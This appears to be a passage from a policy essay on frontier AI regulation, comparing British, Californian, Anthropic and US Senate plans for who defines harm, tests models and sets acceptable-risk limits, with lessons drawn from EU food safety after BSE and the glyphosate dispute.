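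Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers build a good safety case by collecting evidence throughout development, and that engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document produced at the end to justify a release. Both sides would presumably have objected to the Nimrod case. An authority that receives a safety case needs a way to recognise whether it is paper safety.

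One way to check a safety case is to have someone argue that the system is unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did this in three counter-cases, which criticized the tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how the company works. Another is to test whether the people who will sign the case understand it. Barrett and colleagues worry that companies will use AI to write safety cases that look coherent but that nobody in charge understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, revise it, and state what they don't understand. The researchers have written sample tests but haven't tried them yet.

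## Who should measure AI risk, and who should set the limit?

A safety case needs a reader outside the company who can judge it and act on the result. Britain has a government institute that tests frontier models but can't block them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation in the United States has largely stalled. In 2026, British MPs, the state of California and Anthropic published plans to fill the gap. All three agree that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own models, but are much less clear about who decides how much risk is acceptable.

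### Four plans, role by role

Eleven MPs from three parties produced the British plan, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They want the government to take advice from researchers, decide which risks society should accept, and answer to Parliament for that decision. State officials drew up California's plan after consulting four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Anthropic (2026) wrote its *Advanced AI Framework* mainly for the US federal government. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

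| Role | Commons committee | Anthropic | California | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the harm | The government | Lawmakers, using California's definition and four listed risks | The state, in its 2025 law | Congress, in the bill |
| Modelling | Research institutions, as advisers | The developer, then an outside evaluator | The developer, under the 2025 law | The Energy Department |
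| Testing | Testers with a legal right of access | The developer, then an outside evaluator | Independent testers, from training to release | The Energy Department |
| Setting the limit | The government, accountable to Parliament | Nobody by name | The state, through baseline standards | Congress, at a later date |
| Verifying | Independent checkers | An outside evaluator, perhaps a public one in time | Independent verification organisations | The Energy Department |
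| Blocking | A new public power to halt a release | An agency, perhaps only through the courts | The state, in an emergency | A ban on firms that refuse to take part |

The plans are vaguest about the limit. The first of the ten gaps the MPs list in British arrangements is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. California has yet to write its baseline standards. Anthropic's plan would let an agency act against models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe, but doesn't define "significant." Under the Senate bill, the Energy Department would spend about a year preparing a plan for Congress. During that time, a company that took part in the testing could release its model regardless of the results. This clearly separates measuring risk from deciding what to do about it, but for at least a year there would be no limit to compare the measurements with.

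It also matters who defines the harm. Anthropic's four risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, starts from discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new body with strong enforcement powers to oversee the whole AI supply chain. A regulator using Anthropic's list could approve a model that the committee would consider dangerous, even if both trusted the same tests.

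In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's framework. He proposed putting evaluators inside the laboratories, giving the government power to block risky training, and making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is a risk parameter, like an assumed braking rate, and Amodei, who suggested its length, runs one of the companies that would have to wait.

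Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles on 30 November: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). None of them determines who sets the limit. Burnham suggested, as Amodei had, that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories.

### An agency that can't act on its own judgement

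Anthropic's framework is the most detailed of the plans, and its enforcement section shows how easily the power to set a limit can end up in unexpected hands. A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would see the unredacted version, examine the models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The agency could then act on any of four grounds:

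- the developer hasn't published the required documents
- the evaluator is unqualified or has a stake in the result
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access
- the developer or the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards working

The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers "cabined discretion" as one optional safeguard against overreach. It would let the agency act only on those grounds, never on its own assessment of the risk.

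Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident at 1 in 5,000, the evaluator at 1 in 1,000, and the agency's own scientists at 1 in 50. If the evaluator considers 1 in 1,000 insignificant, the agency cannot act, even though its scientists think the risk is twenty times higher. The evaluator, whom voters cannot remove, has in effect chosen the limit.

The restriction is useful because without it, an official who dislikes a company or favours its rival could invent a risk to justify a ban. The EPA's treatment of fine particles shows how much an agency's reading of the evidence can change from one administration to the next. But lawmakers could keep this protection and take back control of the limit by replacing "significant" with a number. The agency would have to act if the evaluator's estimate exceeded that number, and could not act otherwise. The agency's own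 scientists would still have no say, so lawmakers might also let them call for a second evaluation.

The choice of evaluator then becomes the weak point. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, and five qualified evaluators would honestly estimate the same model's risk at 0.4, 0.8, 2, 3 and 6 in 1,000. A company that can choose its evaluator always passes. If the agency assigns one at random, the company passes 40 percent of the time. If the agency assigns two at random and uses the higher estimate, the company passes 10 percent of the time. Anthropic calls a company's choice of a favorable evaluator "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators, assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and pay them from a common fund. These are good ideas, but random assignment still leaves the result partly to luck when estimates differ this much.

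Outsiders also need to see enough to judge the evaluator. Anthropic wants most of the reasoning to be public, and wants evaluators to comment on any redactions a company makes. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons, but the exchange still shows why someone other than the company should have the last word on redactions.

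The framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that earns $400 million and spends $900 million is exempt, however capable its models are. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

### What experts prefer

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists directly who should set thresholds. The researchers, from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. About 127 answered the question on who should set thresholds:

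| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

No statement in the survey scored lower than the one in favour of companies alone. The support for panels is harder to interpret, because the survey described them as including governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. That leaves out almost nobody, so respondents had little reason to disagree. Officials also can't use this support to decide what to do when a panel is divided.

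The experts were clearer about who should do the verification, scoring accredited third parties at 1.28, state bodies at 0.89 and the companies themselves at 0.79. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under them (1.44). Respondents from the private sector were less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 compared with 1.33).

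The survey is less useful for deciding where to set the limit. Respondents gave mild and nearly equal support, with scores around 0.6, to using expert opinion, comparison with other industries and cost-benefit analysis. They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life, which is the basis of Starr's method. Their average score was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically stop a release, mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates.

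These results describe the views of one group at one time. Over two-thirds of the people invited already belonged to the OECD's expert network, and nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea.

The public had a smaller part. An open consultation on the OECD's website drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. Its six questions covered computing power, other types of threshold and how governments might set them, but none was about how likely a disaster people would accept. The experts gave public input a score of 0.66, well below the 1.43 for academic institutions. Some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That doubt is reasonable if the public is choosing a cyber benchmark, but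 weak if it is deciding how many deaths are too many.

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed the same questions with people from AI companies, the EU AI Office, nuclear power and aviation at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the OECD's account, participants acknowledged that thresholds are full of value judgements and that a precise probability can hide them. Some thought that nuclear and aviation limits apply poorly to frontier AI because it is new, changes constantly and has many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss limits. They also warned of groupthink, since most developers had chosen the same few dangers. Participants did not settle what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

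### Lawmakers, regulators, companies, standards bodies or citizens

Lawmakers have the strongest claim to choose the limit, because the people who bear the risk can vote them out. They know little about AI, but they don't need to know much to decide that a billion-dollar incident is serious, or that 1 chance in 1,000 a year is too high. Their main weakness is that they act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) points out that AI can change completely in the years Congress may need to pass a law.

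California has moved faster than that, though its approach to shutting models down has changed. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the 2025 law left this requirement out. In November 2026, however, Newsom recommended giving the state an emergency shutdown power. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on the recommendations in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

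The objection that lawmakers act too slowly matters less for a limit on harm, which could last for decades, as Britain's figures for tolerable risk have. The capability thresholds derived from that limit might need revising every few months, and lawmakers would struggle to keep up.

Expert regulators are better placed than legislators to set technical rules, because they can hire specialists, see confidential tests and change a rule without waiting for an election. California's lawmakers considered giving the Attorney General the power to change technical rules but took it out of the final law. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature has to pass them, which leaves elected officials in charge of details they will struggle to follow.

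A regulator gets its legitimacy, and some of its weaknesses, from whoever appoints it. An administration can replace the experts, as American administrations have twice done with air quality advisers. Industry can also capture an agency without any corruption, because so few people understand the technology. The later careers of contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, show how small this group is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that helps to run the law, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make their advice wrong, but they do mean that a regulator will often deal with former colleagues at the companies it oversees. Anthropic has suggested a cooling-off period for evaluators, which would make sense for regulators too.

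Companies know their models best and can change a threshold overnight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Karpf argues that under current incentives, technology develops in whichever direction makes money. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is on the other side of politics but voiced a similar suspicion. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Both may be right about the motive, but the plan should still be judged on its content. A rule that brings in outside evaluators and lets a government stop training would limit Anthropic as well. Any number or exemption that suits the company proposing it deserves distrust.

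Standards bodies do best on consistency between countries. IEEE's assumptions for automated cars and Europe's building codes both give many jurisdictions a common method. Their committees know the subject well enough to write a formula, but they usually depend on volunteers from industry, so they are poorly suited to choosing the values the formula leaves open. A standards body for AI could publish the method and leave the limit open, instead of building in a target probability as American engineers do for snow loads.

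Citizens' panels are the hardest to lobby because nobody knows in advance who will sit on them. Organisers draw members at random, give them evidence and time, and ask for recommendations. Ireland used a panel of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion, which shows that ordinary people can deal with a divisive question over several weekends. But a small panel is a noisy measure of public opinion. If 55 percent of the population would reject a risk, a random panel of 100 still has about a 13 percent chance of producing a majority that accepts it. Whoever picks the expert witnesses can also bias the result. Panels are therefore better suited to advising lawmakers than replacing them, especially on questions lawmakers prefer to avoid, such as how to compare a rare catastrophe with frequent small losses.

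None of the five can make countries agree. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming among American states around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules. But two states could require the same document and tolerate very different risks. Such differences do little harm with bridges, because a weak bridge in one state doesn't endanger drivers in another. But a model that anyone can download is available in every country at once, so the most lenient country's limit can become everyone's. Partly for this reason, the MPs want a global convention on AI safety, and they are taking evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

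### Europe's answer to mad cow disease

In food safety, Europe has already tried having one body measure risk and another decide what to do about it. British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The ministry that handled the response was responsible for both promoting farming and protecting consumers, and for years ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. More than 170 people in Britain eventually died of it.

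The European Commission's arrangement was little better, because its veterinary advisers worked under the department for agriculture. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 1997 that British officials had influenced the advice too much and that the Commission had put the beef market ahead of public health. The Commission moved its scientific committees to the department for consumer protection that year. In 2002 a new food law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

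Under that law, EFSA assesses risks and publishes its opinions. The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. They must take EFSA's opinion into account, but they may also consider other legitimate factors, such as cost or tradition, and take precautions when the science is uncertain. A government can reject a product that EFSA considers safe, as long as it gives a reason other than disagreement with EFSA's reading of the laboratory results.

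As a result, the people who estimate the risk no longer work for the people who promote the industry, and anyone can see when politicians depart from the scientific advice. The law also dealt with disputes between scientists. In 1999 France kept out British beef after the EU lifted its ban, because the French food agency disagreed with the EU's advisers. Ending the dispute took a court case and three years. Now, if EFSA and a national agency disagree on a serious point, they must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document that explains where they differ.

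It is harder to show that separation made food safer. BSE declined mainly because governments banned the feed that spread it and kept infected tissue out of food, and much of that happened before EFSA existed. The reform most clearly helped people tell whether a decision came from the scientific evidence or from politics.

### Glyphosate

A disagreement over the weedkiller glyphosate strained the arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies had answered different questions with different evidence. The cancer agency considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, used published studies, and included the products that farmers spray. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also relied on unpublished studies from the manufacturers.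 Assessors still had to choose which studies to count, even though politicians were kept out of the assessment.

In 2017, more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and to have public authorities, instead of manufacturers, commission the safety studies. The EU met the second demand only in part. Manufacturers still pay for the studies, but since 2021 they must register each one before it starts, and EFSA publishes the results when an application arrives. A company can no longer quietly drop a study that went badly. AI developers could register their evaluations in the same way.

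The political half of the system did worse than the scientific half. A decision needs the votes of 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. In 2017 the governments approved the weedkiller glyphosate for five more years by a narrow margin. In 2023 they failed to reach a majority either for or against a ten-year renewal. France and Germany, which together have about a third of the population, were among those that abstained. When both abstain, almost every other country has to vote in favour for a proposal to pass. The approval was about to expire, so the Commission renewed it on its own. Governments that disliked glyphosate could blame the Commission, and the Commission could point to EFSA. Lawmakers who want an accountable decision on AI should settle in advance what happens if nobody is willing to take responsibility for it.

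In its 2023 assessment, EFSA found no critical concern for human health, animals or the environment, but it reached no firm conclusion about biodiversity, partly because nobody had agreed which plants and animals the rules were meant to protect or how much loss would count. DeepMind's reviewers also lacked an agreed definition of "severe harm". Without such definitions, an assessor has to either leave the question unanswered or make a policy decision.

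### The case against two bodies

Critics of separation, including the American committee of 1983, have some good arguments, and AI makes some of the drawbacks worse. EFSA took about three years from receiving a full application to reach its 2023 conclusion on glyphosate, while developers often replace a frontier model within months. Two agencies would also compete for the same few specialists, and a regulator without specialists of its own would struggle to tell whether the assessor's report was sound.

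Britain has another reason to keep its AI Security Institute separate from the regulator, since the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April that the institute's role is to build evidence that informs government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the institute could also ban a model, companies might show it less. This argument would be much weaker if Parliament gave testers a legal right of access, as the MPs want.

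The institute has already shown how its role could work. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and stressed how uncertain this was. The next day Burnham read from the letter in front of MPs and promised to publish it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced the government's response that afternoon. The scientists gave their assessment and a politician answered for the policy in two days instead of three years, although a general warning is much easier to pass on than a verdict on one company's model.

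The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a frontier AI regulator, but notes disagreement over whether to create one while safety standards are so immature. It mentions giving ministers interim powers as one possibility. That would quickly put an accountable person in charge, but it would also tempt a minister who wants investment to interpret test results too favourably. Any such power should therefore come with a duty to publish the technical advice ministers receive.

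The best reply to the critics is that the 1983 committee compared public servants with other public servants, none of whom sold the chemicals. In frontier AI, the company that sells the model still both measures the risk and sets the limit. Moving these jobs out of the company matters far more than whether one public body or two then does them. A single agency could do both if it published its assessment before making its decision and explained any difference between them.
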